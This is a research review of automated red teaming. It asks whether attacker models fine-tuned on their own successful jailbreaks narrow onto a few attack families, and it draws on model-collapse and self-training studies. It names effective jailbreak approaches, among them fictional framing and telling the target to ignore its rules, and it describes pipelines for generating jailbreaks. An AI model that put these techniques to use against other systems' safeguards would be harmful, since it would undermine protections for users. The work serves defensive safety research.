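When the judge gives a score, developers also have to choose a cutoff for success, as in MART. Russo shows the effect of this choice with an example of 100 options, where one reliably scores about 0.9 and the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. A fairly high cutoff works better than weighting the options by their scores, because the reliable option usually passes and the others usually fail. A cutoff that is too high selects erratic options that occasionally get an extreme score, which makes the average result worse.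 A very strict judge could therefore fill an attacker's training set with prompts that rarely work but sometimes draw an extreme reply.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in image generators, in theory and experiments. The models train repeatedly on their own output after someone picks a favorite from every $K$ samples. If a model trains only on these favorites, its average reward approaches the highest level it could reach at the start, and differences in reward between its samples vanish. In experiments on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, picking images by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

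Picking one of $K$ samples is gentler than keeping only successes in one respect, because no image can become more than $K$ times as common in a single round. When only successes are kept, the limit is 1 divided by the average success rate, so a prompt can become ten times as common if 10% of attempts succeed and a hundred times as common if 1% do. Selection can therefore be strongest when the target resists most attacks.

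### The cross-entropy method

Repeatedly sampling solutions, keeping the best and refitting to them is an established way to solve optimization problems, and by the mid-2000s its users had already found that the search could narrow too early. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) describes the procedure. The method draws a batch of solutions from a probability distribution, keeps a fixed top share, often 1% to 10%, fits the distribution to those and repeats. De Boer and colleagues note that the refit is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation on the selected samples, which is also what supervised fine-tuning does.

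Unlike success filtering, the cross-entropy method ranks solutions and always keeps the best few, so it never runs out of training data. Its distributions are also simple enough to fit exactly.

In one of the tutorial's examples, the method has to find a hidden string of ten binary digits using only the number of correct digits in each guess. It starts with a 50% chance of a 1 in every position, makes 50 guesses per round and keeps five. After one round, the five kept guesses agreed on four of the ten digits, so the method fixed those digits. All four were correct, and it found the whole string by round three. If one had been wrong, the method could never have found the string, because it would not have guessed the other digit in that position again.

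De Boer and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing, which blends the newly fitted probabilities with the old ones. They found that a weight of 0.4 to 0.9 on the new probabilities worked best. With a weight of 0.7, a family that held 2% of the prompts and had no successes in one round would still make up 0.6% of the next. Perez and colleagues' single training pass may have had a similar effect, since it probably moved their attacker only part of the way toward the filtered questions.

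In *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*, Szita and Lőrincz (2006) added random noise when tuning a Tetris program that scores possible moves with 21 weights. Thiery and Scherrer (2009) repeated the experiment ten times for each setting in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*. In each round, the method drew 100 sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, played one game with each, and refitted the distribution to the best ten sets.

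Without noise, the runs stopped improving after about 20 rounds, and the final programs cleared between 100 and 3,000 rows per game. Thiery and Scherrer also tried adding a constant amount to the distribution's variance after each refit, which kept the distribution from becoming too narrow. All ten runs then reached 100,000 to 200,000 rows. When the added amount shrank over time, the results varied more, from 5,000 to 250,000 rows.

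A distribution over 21 numbers is far simpler than a language model, so the size of this effect may not carry over to attackers. But the result shows that narrowing too early can limit success as well as coverage. When Thiery and Scherrer scored each set of weights more accurately by playing more games, the method improved in fewer rounds but didn't end up with better programs. For an attacker, the closest equivalent of the added noise is probably a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely prompts more common.

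### How close is this to reinforcement learning?

Much of the evidence on attackers comes from reinforcement learning, so it matters how similar its updates are to those from training on successes. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, changes a model's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Russo proved that if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first step of training on successes points in exactly the same direction as a REINFORCE step. It is longer by a factor of 1 divided by the success rate, so at a 10% success rate it is ten times as long.

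Subtracting the average reward, as in the method Tava used, gives failures negative weights. This makes each step less noisy but doesn't change its average direction, because a reward that is the same for every prompt has no expected effect.

REINFORCE and success filtering differ after the first step. In its basic form, REINFORCE draws new prompts before every step. Success filtering takes many steps on the same batch, which move the attacker toward a distribution $p_1$ that stays fixed as the attacker changes. Results from reinforcement learning are therefore good evidence about which attacks the update favors, but weaker evidence about how far the attacker moves in a round and how many attack families it loses by chance.

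### Where the idealization fails

The guarantees behind the ideal update apply to models that can change each probability independently. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that a closely related method reaches the best possible behavior, but only without function approximation, meaning without a model, such as a neural network, that has to generalize. Attackers are neural networks, so their updates differ from the ideal one in several ways.

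A real attacker only approximates $p_1$. If its loss, summed over a whole prompt, is $\Delta$ above the minimum, then by Russo's bound its success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the ideal. A $\Delta$ of 0.02 keeps it within 10 percentage points. If the loss is 0.02 above the minimum on each token of a 30-token prompt, $\Delta$ is 0.6 and the bound widens to about 55 points, which is almost no guarantee. The bound also covers only the success rate, so an attacker could match the ideal rate and still write a different mix of attacks.

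The way developers average the loss can also favor short prompts. The supervised fine-tuning objective given earlier averages over the tokens in each prompt, so every prompt has the same total weight regardless of length. A perfect fit to that objective gives each prompt a probability proportional to $p_0(x)s(x)/|x|$. If two prompts work equally well and one is twice as long, the longer one's probability relative to the shorter one halves every round, falling to 1/16 of its starting value after four rounds. Dividing the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the training set instead removes this bias.

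Brun and Sun's result implies that the ideal attacker never writes anything it couldn't already write. But a language model gives almost any text some small probability, and training on one prompt also makes similar prompts more likely, including ones it has never written. This could bring back a family of prompts that the last training set missed. It could also speed up narrowing, because prompts that resemble successful ones become more common even if they fail. We can't tell from the calculation which effect is stronger.

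If the attacker writes each prompt in response to a seed prompt, the formula applies separately to each seed. Suppose developers always supply seeds from families A to D in the original proportions, and the attacker's prompts stay in the same family as their seeds. The mix of families among its attempts would then stay at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and narrowing could only happen within families. In MART, however, the successes of one round become the inputs of the next. If every success gets the same number of new attempts, the families follow the table above again.

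**A changing target.** If developers retrain the target between rounds, the success rates change and the single power $s(x)^T$ becomes a product of different rates:

$$p_T(x)\propto p_0(x)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}s_t(x).$$

Retraining the target tends to lower the success rates of the families the attacker uses most, which works against selection but doesn't necessarily keep the mix broad. Suppose the target learned to resist family D after the first round, cutting family D's success rate from 40% to 5%, while the other rates stayed the same. Family C would then make up about 90% of the prompts after round four, so the attacker would have narrowed just as much, but onto a different family.

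## Do other models narrow when trained on their own filtered output?

Models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to lose variety, with or without a filter. Most of the evidence comes from image generators and small language models rather than attackers, so it is a better guide to whether attackers would narrow than to how quickly. The closest parallel to success filtering is training a model on its own correct answers to problems. Over the first few rounds, these models become more accurate, but their solutions become less varied.

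### Retraining without a filter

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually drift away from the original data, losing the rare cases first. Model collapse is broader than mode collapse because the models also start to produce things that the original data never contained.

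Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then gave it every 64-token block of that text, had it write the next 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the results, repeating this for nine generations. Each fine-tuning run started from a pre-trained model, so errors passed between generations mainly through the data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

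More of the generated text came to have a high probability under the first model, but the output also began to include text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Shumailov and colleagues also tried penalizing repeated phrases, which made the later models worse.

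The chance loss described earlier, in which a rare item misses one training set and never returns, explains part of this narrowing. Shumailov and colleagues add that if every model copies its sample perfectly, the process can stop only when a single item is left. An item's chance of being the one left equals its share at the start, so by chance alone, an attack family that began with 10% of the prompts would end up as the only family in one run out of ten. This can take a very long time with large samples, and Shumailov and colleagues note that a real model may not collapse completely within a few generations.

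Their loop had no filter, but it generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so already favored typical text. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such a preference directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. Many image generators have a setting that makes images more realistic by keeping them close to the model's most typical outputs. Alemohammad and colleagues retrained generators of faces and handwritten digits on their own output with this setting on and off. They measured precision (how realistic the images are) and recall (how much of the range of real images they cover).

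With the sampling setting off, precision and recall both fell, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With it on, precision rose but recall fell even faster. The digits stayed legible, but the model produced roughly one version of each of the ten. An attacker could narrow in a similar way while its success rate still looked good. However, the preference here came from a sampling setting, with no outside judge involved.

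### Replacing or accumulating the data

In both experiments, loss was highest when each model was trained only on its predecessor's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this method, which replaces the old data, with accumulation, which keeps the original data and every generation's output in the training set. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, starting each generation from a newly initialized model. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

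| Model | First generation (real data) | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Fourth, replaced with a larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

By the tenth generation, the GPT-2 model trained by replacement had a loss of 2.91. Accumulation also provides more data, so the last column shows a test in which the replaced set grew as fast as the accumulated one. The model still got worse, though more slowly.

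Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error exactly for a simple case, a series of linear models in which each is fitted to the noisy output of the one before. If $E_1$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1.$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large under replacement and about 1.5 times as large under accumulation. Under accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64 times, because the data added in generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the training set, so the new noise has less and less influence. Replacing the data with a set that grows at the same rate makes the error about 2.9 times as large after ten generations.

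Loss is only indirect evidence about variety, though a model that forgets a kind of story will have a higher loss on held-out examples of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that researchers have used "model collapse" for at least four different things, including error that grows without limit and convergence on one or a few kinds of output, and only the latter is narrowing. Their clearest evidence about variety comes from a model that generates celebrity faces. Under replacement, it eventually produced a single face. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories became rare. The accumulation model could still draw glasses when reconstructing real photos, so it had kept the ability even though it seldom used it.

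The two groups disagree about what accumulation achieves. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same results and argue that the damage levels off. The disagreement matters little for an attacker that trains for four or five rounds, because both groups found that keeping the real data slows the decline.

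Alemohammad and colleagues got the best results when they added new real data in every generation. With enough of it, neither quality nor variety declined, and the models converged to the same result regardless of their starting point. In simulations with simple bell-shaped distributions, a moderate amount of generated data even helped, but the safe amount was smaller when sampling favored typical output more strongly. The equivalent for an attacker model would be new human-written prompts in every round, which is the expense that automated red teaming tries to avoid.

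Later theoretical work hasn't settled how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the steady loss of information about the real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews differing results. Some proofs show that training is stable if the first model is accurate and the share of real data stays high, while another result shows that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. It suggests that new real data in every round may be necessary over the long run.

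In all of these experiments, accumulation keeps the original data, which no model wrote. In an attacker's buffer of past successes, even the oldest entries have already passed through the filter once.

### A theorem about filtered output

The loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, in which someone picks a favorite from every $K$ samples, does have a filter. The chance of picking image $x_k$ depends on its reward $r$:

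$$P(\text{pick }x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

When $K$ is very large, the next model's probability of producing an image $x$ is the previous model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)}$ and divided by the average of $e^{r}$. If $x$ is instead a prompt and $e^{r(x)}$ is the probability $s(x)$ that it succeeds, this is the reweighting formula for success filtering. The theorem therefore covers an ideal attacker whose target and judge never change.

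The first result says how much the average reward must rise in each round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach. As in Russo's result, the gain grows with the variance. In the four-family example, the formula guarantees a rise of at least 2.8 percentage points in the first round, and the actual rise was 8.5. Over many rounds, the average approaches the maximum and the variance vanishes.

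The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the first model sometimes produces outputs close to that limit. It also assumes that every model fits its training data perfectly, that samples are unlimited, and that people's preferences stay the same. Under the slightly stronger assumption that the first model sometimes produces the very best outputs, Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the final model produces only those outputs, in their original relative proportions. If two attack families tied for the highest success rate, an ideal attacker would keep both and lose all the others. With finite samples, chance would eventually remove one of the two as well.

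The experiments used CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 for the next round of training. When the reward was how much an image looked like an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence, the mix of classes became more and more uneven, even though the reward didn't favor any class directly.

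When real images made up two thirds of each training set, the classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward still rose for a while before leveling off. The theory also predicts that the reward stays above its starting level. It limits how far the model can move from the real data, but only if filtered samples make up less than $1/K$ of the training set. This condition looks much stricter than necessary. Keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images suggests that $K$ was about 20, which would allow only 5% filtered data, but the model was stable with 33%.

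The same argument works for an ideal attacker if we replace $K$ with 1 divided by the starting success rate. If 10% of its attacks succeed at first, the guarantee holds as long as successes make up less than 10% of the training data and the rest matches the attacker's original output. With such a small share of successes, the attacker would have little room to improve.

Two later papers do not assume that the person choosing is honest and consistent. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), some of the choices are made to mislead the model. Adding real images brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited number was not enough to undo the damage. For attacker models, the nearest equivalent is a judge whose errors all favor the same kind of prompt.

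*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies the case where people's preferences change along with the model. It identifies a collapse in diversity and a drift in preferences as the main risks, and gives a method for choosing the reference data and how much of it to mix in. A target that trains against the attacker also changes what counts as success, but the effect may be the opposite. If people come to like whatever they see most often, their choices reinforce the model's most common outputs, whereas retraining the target makes the attacker's most common attacks less successful.

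### What an outside check adds

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked whether filtering can prevent a drop in quality when a model trains on generated data. They used a single round of retraining and measured accuracy, so their results bear on whether an attacker's prompts would get worse, but not on whether they would become less varied.

One model predicted the eigenvalues of matrices, and 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the correct values. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, the best of the 50 was right 60.4% of the time, but the one the model rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time, so its ratings didn't help identify the correct answers. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original. Training on answers selected by a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy.

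The checker didn't have to be perfect. Let $\phi$ be the chance that it keeps a correct example and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple classifier with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds completely if the share of wrong examples before filtering is below

$$p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and fails completely if it is above. The threshold is the point where right and wrong examples are equally common among those that pass the filter. In the matrix experiment, the new model started to beat the original at a $p_*$ of about 0.65. A checker that keeps every correct answer has that score when it also lets through about half of the wrong ones.

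A judge can be on the right side of this threshold in one round and on the wrong side in a later one, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 prompts with a true success rate of 10%, it passes 90 real successes and 45 false ones. If the target becomes harder to attack and the true rate falls to 1%, it passes 9 real successes and about 50 false ones, so most of the attacker's training data are now mistakes.

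Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model isn't always a better filter. They had Llama 2 summarize news articles, then tried several ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the summaries Llama 3 selected worked no better than training on a random sample. Letting Llama 2 choose its own best summaries worked better. They attribute this partly to Llama 2 choosing from many more articles than it had trained on, which gave it access to new information.

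### Models trained on their own correct solutions

The closest match to success filtering comes from training models to solve problems. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) fine-tuned three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on problems with known answers. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 solutions to every training problem, and they fine-tuned it on the ones that reached the right answer. Each round used only the newest solutions and continued from the current weights, so this is success filtering with replacement.

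The table gives accuracy in percent on test problems, before the first round of self-training and at the best round after it.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 65.4 → 72.2 | 73.4 → 77.8 | 75.4 → 78.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 68.9 | 66.4 → 69.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 15.4 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
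| Short programs (MBPP) | 19.0 → 21.4 | 35.2 → 35.8 | 44.2 → 44.8 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the gains leveled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds. The figures are also slightly inflated, because Wu and colleagues picked the best round by its score on the same test. The programming benchmark has 500 test problems, so a gain of 0.6 points means three more problems solved.

As accuracy rose, the solutions became less varied and the models did worse on problems unlike those they had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this self-improvement reversal and report it as a general pattern of repeated self-training. Their experiments included DPO, which also learns from wrong answers, so training on failures may not be enough to keep a model's output varied.

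The loss of variety is surprising because a written solution is either right or wrong, and in that case the ideal update changes nothing after the first round. If variety keeps falling in later rounds, something that the calculation leaves out must be responsible. Possible causes, all of which also apply to an attacker model, are the limited number of samples, the way a neural network makes texts similar to its training data more likely, and the sampling settings. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75 and left out the least likely words at each step, so every round removed some unusual solutions, correct or not.

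Their filter also favors easy problems. A problem that the model solves in 45 of 50 attempts contributes fifteen times as many training examples as one it solves in 3. Every problem comes back in every round, so a hard problem's share of the examples can still recover later, whereas MART may not return to a hard attack family.

In the same experiments, repeated DPO, which also learns from failures, reached higher accuracy than repeated training on successes in the eight combinations of model and benchmark where more than half of the first model's answers were correct. In the four where less than half were correct, training on successes alone did better, though in one case by only 0.1 points. Most attackers facing a hardened target succeed far less than half the time, so if the pattern carried over, success filtering might raise their success rate more than DPO would. Nobody has shown that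 the pattern carries over, and accuracy doesn't measure variety.

### Where attackers differ

The target and the judge give an attacker outside information that a model retrained on its own unfiltered output lacks. A prompt about jackrabbits would draw a harmless reply and success filtering would discard it, so the attacker is unlikely to drift into nonsense unless the judge mistakes replies to nonsense for harmful ones. But the filter removes variety through selection, in addition to the variety lost by chance without a filter. Attackers also tend to have less data than the models in these experiments. The image generator of Ferbach and colleagues trained on 2,500 selected images per round, compared with about 100 prompts in the earlier example based on MART.

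A red-team target can also learn to resist the attacker's most common output, as it does in MART. None of these experiments included an opponent that adapted in this way.

Researchers who study model collapse can compare each model generation's output with the real data. They can't do this for attacker models, because nobody has a complete collection of the attacks that would work on a given target. Seed prompts are the nearest substitute, but an attacker's distance from them doesn't show whether it has narrowed or has found weaknesses that the seeds' writers missed.

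Equation-solving models and attacker models differ most in the consequences of narrowing. A model that solves every equation by the same reliable method still gets full marks on a test of equations, and fails only on problems that need another method. An attacker with one reliable attack also scores well, but it leaves the target's other weaknesses unexposed.

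## Has narrowing been measured in attacker models?

Yes, but nearly all the measurements come from reinforcement learning. The best data for supervised fine-tuning on successes come from Perez and colleagues, who ran a single round and found that their attacker became more successful and somewhat less varied.

### One round of fine-tuning on successes

Perez and colleagues compared their fine-tuned attacker's questions with questions from several other sources. One was few-shot prompting, which doesn't change the attacker's weights. Each prompt included five questions from the original half million, chosen with a strong preference for those that had drawn offensive replies. They also trained three attackers with reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned one and varying the penalty for drifting from it. The last source was questions that paid human adversaries had written to provoke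 chatbots.

In the table, lower Self-BLEU and higher figures in the last two columns mean more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) | Entropy of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 | 9.20 |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 9.08 |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 | 8.94 |
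| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 8.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 | 7.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 | 6.81 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 | 9.25 |

Fine-tuning on successes worked about as well as few-shot prompting but reduced variety more, raising Self-BLEU by 7.5 points compared with 2 points for few-shot prompting. The human questions were more varied than the fine-tuned attacker's questions and drew more offensive replies.

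The fine-tuned attacker lost far less variety than the two attackers with weaker penalties, but it also had less opportunity to change. The researchers trained it for a single pass, using the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on held-back successes. The reinforcement learning attacker with the strongest penalty also stayed close to its starting point. It was nearly as varied as the fine-tuned attacker and drew more offensive replies. The amount an attacker changes during training may therefore matter at least as much as the training method.

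All of these measures count words, so they can't show whether any attack family disappeared. A small loss after one round also doesn't reliably predict the effect of four rounds. In the calculation with four families, the first round made the mix more even, and the narrowing began in the second.

### Several rounds of fine-tuning on successes

No published experiment seems to track the variety of an attacker's prompts over several rounds of this update, though one may exist that is hard to find. Ge and colleagues report that MART's attacker wrote less varied prompts when it read three examples at a time instead of one, but they give no figure for variety by round. Wang and colleagues published the share of prompts in each family for two iterations, but the largest change probably came from retraining the target.

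The closest match is *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for building a collection of jailbreak conversations. It repeatedly fine-tunes three attackers on all the successes so far. In each round, the attackers write a conversation for every harmful goal they haven't yet achieved. Conversations that work against enough of the five targets and stay close to the goal join the training set. If a conversation works against only some targets, another model rewrites it, and the rewrite joins if it works well enough. The success rate rose in every round, and one attacker passed 50% against one of the targets within five rounds.

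Song and colleagues also report that the mix of harm categories held steady from round to round. But a harm category describes what a prompt asks for, which the researchers largely control because the goals come from a fixed list of 3,010 and a goal leaves the list once an attacker achieves it. An attacker could cover every category while using the same approach each time.

The finished collection scored higher for diversity than four other sets of multi-turn jailbreaks (0.942, against 0.843 for the next best). The score covers the pooled output of three attackers over all rounds, plus 2,201 conversations from earlier datasets, so it can't show whether any one attacker narrowed.

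Sun and colleagues write that their attacker, ADV-LLM, gradually raises the probability of tokens that appear often in successful attacks. But they describe this as how the method learns, and they lower the sampling temperature at the same time.

### Reports of narrowing in reinforcement learning

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that its attackers, trained with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), settled on a narrow set of framings. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method described earlier that weights each prompt by its score relative to its group's average.

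The entropy of the attacker's token choices fell steadily during training. The researchers also read a sample of prompts from a trained attacker and found that almost all of them presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. They didn't publish the untrained attacker's variety on the same measures, so how much variety it lost is unknown.

Other parts of this attacker's training also encouraged uniform prompts. A judge graded each reply on relevance, harm and detail, so partial compliance earned some reward. A second reward scored the prompt itself, partly on whether it followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions. The researchers suggest giving the attacker several sets of instructions, but they hadn't tried this.

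They tried two ways of keeping the token choices more random. They trained three copies of the attacker for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, then had each copy write eight prompts per request.

| | No control | Bonus for random token choices | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
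| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered the success rate by about ten points and made the prompts look more varied. Some now mentioned a documentary or a training course instead of a novel, but they still placed the same request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. A slightly larger bonus made the output incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker's strategies narrow, and that more random wording doesn't undo this.

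Narrow attacks may also have left gaps in the target's defenses. After training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the target gave harmful replies to 4.7% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and to 24.0% of a collection of older jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. A target trained by another method had the same rate on HarmBench but a rate of 10.3% on the older jailbreaks. The two methods differ in many ways, so this result may have other causes.

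The attackers in *SEMA* (2026), which learn to write whole conversations through GRPO, also each develop a fairly narrow style. Separate training runs produce noticeably different styles, even with the same data and starting model. Prompts from 14 such attackers had a mean embedding distance of 0.38, between those of two other multi-turn methods (0.29 and 0.47). The 14 attackers also differed in their base models, targets and conversation lengths, so it's unclear how much of that variety came from repeated training alone.

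The final styles differ between runs, so chance early in training probably affects them along with selection. Developers could use this variation by pooling prompts from several attackers, though they would have to train each one.

### Three runs with a success-only reward

Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing with a direct measure of variety. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The reward was 1 if the judge marked the target's reply as harmful and 0 otherwise, so the attacker learned from the same verdicts that success filtering uses. After every two attacker updates, the target was trained to refuse some of the attacks that had worked.

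Each of three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates. Before each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. After each update, it wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. Tava tested these against the original target, so a rise in success couldn't come from a change in the target. Variety here means attack diversity retention, the share of the untrained attacker's embedding spread that remains.

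The table shows the three runs in order, separated by slashes. First-try success is the share of the 26 requests for which the first prompt worked.

| Attacker updates | Spread kept | Spread kept, matched for length | First-try success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| 8 | 1.08 / 0.84 / 0.79 | 1.29 / 0.86 / 0.99 | 42 / 4 / 35 |
| 16 | 0.67 / 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.99 | 92 / 38 / 58 |
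| 24 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.68 / 0.72 | 85 / 58 / 77 |

By the end, all three attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their initial spread while becoming far more successful. In the last evaluation, prompts were less varied than at the start for 22 to 24 of the 25 requests that could be compared.

Spread fell unevenly. It reached 1.41 times its starting level after one update in the first run and 1.66 times after two updates in the second. In the first run it also recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again. Someone who stopped the experiment after a few updates could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

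**Length.** To control for prompt length, Tava compared pairs of prompts within bands of similar length, which reduced the measured final loss of spread to between 28% and 32%. The 95% intervals for the corresponding ratios, where 1 means no loss, all stayed below 1. But all three extended above 0.75, the level Tava had set in advance as a clear reduction, and one reached 0.84. The adjustment is also incomplete because, in two of the runs, at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs fell into the longest band from update 11 onward, and that band has no upper limit. Length probably explains some of the loss but not most of it.

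Tava also sorted the successful prompts into seven attack families, assigning each prompt to the family whose short description had the nearest embedding. The table shows each family's share of successes in percent, pooled across the three runs. The last row is calculated from these shares.

| Family | Untrained attacker | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 0.0 | 14.4 | 63.2 |
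| Asking for the content in another format | 65.0 | 53.2 | 15.7 |
| Telling the target to ignore its rules | 30.0 | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| A harmless-looking backstory | 0.0 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Three other families | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Effective number of families | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The first column is based on only 20 successes, so the early rise in the effective number of families may be due to chance. The shift to fictional framing is much clearer. Tava checked whether longer prompts might explain it and found that fictional framing gained a similar share among short, medium and long prompts.

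At the last update, fictional framing accounted for 79% of successes in the first run, 63% in the second and 32% in the third. The first run had about two effective families over its last four updates, while the third stayed between about 3.5 and 4.4 throughout. The third run still lost as much embedding spread as the first, so much of its narrowing probably took place within families.

Tava decided to end training after seeing the results for update 22, partly because of the budget. By then, the intervals for spread were below 0.75 in every run. Stopping then makes the final figures look firmer than they are, because a later recovery like the one in the first run would never appear. The final check used newly sampled prompts, but 47% to 74% of them were identical to prompts from the previous evaluation. Tava also never scored the requests set aside for a final test. The broad decline was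 well under way before the decision to stop, so stopping early casts more doubt on the exact size of the loss than on whether it occurred.

### Where does the narrowing begin?

In a follow-up, Tava looked for the cause in the records of those three runs and in three new ones. There were six candidates:

1. The target learns to refuse earlier attacks, so fewer kinds of attack still work.
2. Some attacks work better than others against a given target and judge, and any attacker that learns from success moves toward them.
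3. The reward makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and the effect compounds.
4. Each update trains on at most 512 of the 1,536 new prompts, and the selection may favor certain attacks.
5. A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range that it leaves only slowly.
6. The measure falls for another reason, such as longer prompts.

The new runs started from the same models and used the same 96 training requests. In one, the target trained against the attacker as before. In another, the target stayed fixed. The last retrained the target but halved the attacker's learning rate. Success here is the share of all test prompts that worked against the original target.

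| | Retrained target | Fixed target | Retrained target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread kept after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread kept after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with spread below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success after 12 updates (%) | 50.0 | 61.1 | 16.3 |
| Success after 24 updates (%) | 83.7 | 67.3 | 53.4 |

The attacker narrowed even when the target never changed, so narrowing doesn't require an adapting target. Tava could also rule out the selection of training prompts as the cause, because the random selection was as varied as the full set. Large updates can't be the main cause either, since the run with half the learning rate made only small updates but still lost 30% of its spread. Matching for length removed about half of that loss. Much of the narrowing in the other two runs remained after matching, and their length-matched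 figures at update 24 were 0.68 and 0.57.

The remaining candidates are a lasting difference in how well attacks work and a reward that reinforces the better ones. Tava measured the difference by finding each new prompt's nearest neighbor among the previous batch's prompts for the same request. Over updates 2 to 12, new prompts succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often when that neighbor had succeeded than when it had failed, and the gap was almost the same in all three runs.

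The attacker also came to reuse one four-word opening, which late in training appeared in 80% to 92% of its prompts in the fixed-target run and 83% to 88% in the retrained-target run. Prompts for different requests became more alike too, so the attacker was applying one approach to everything.

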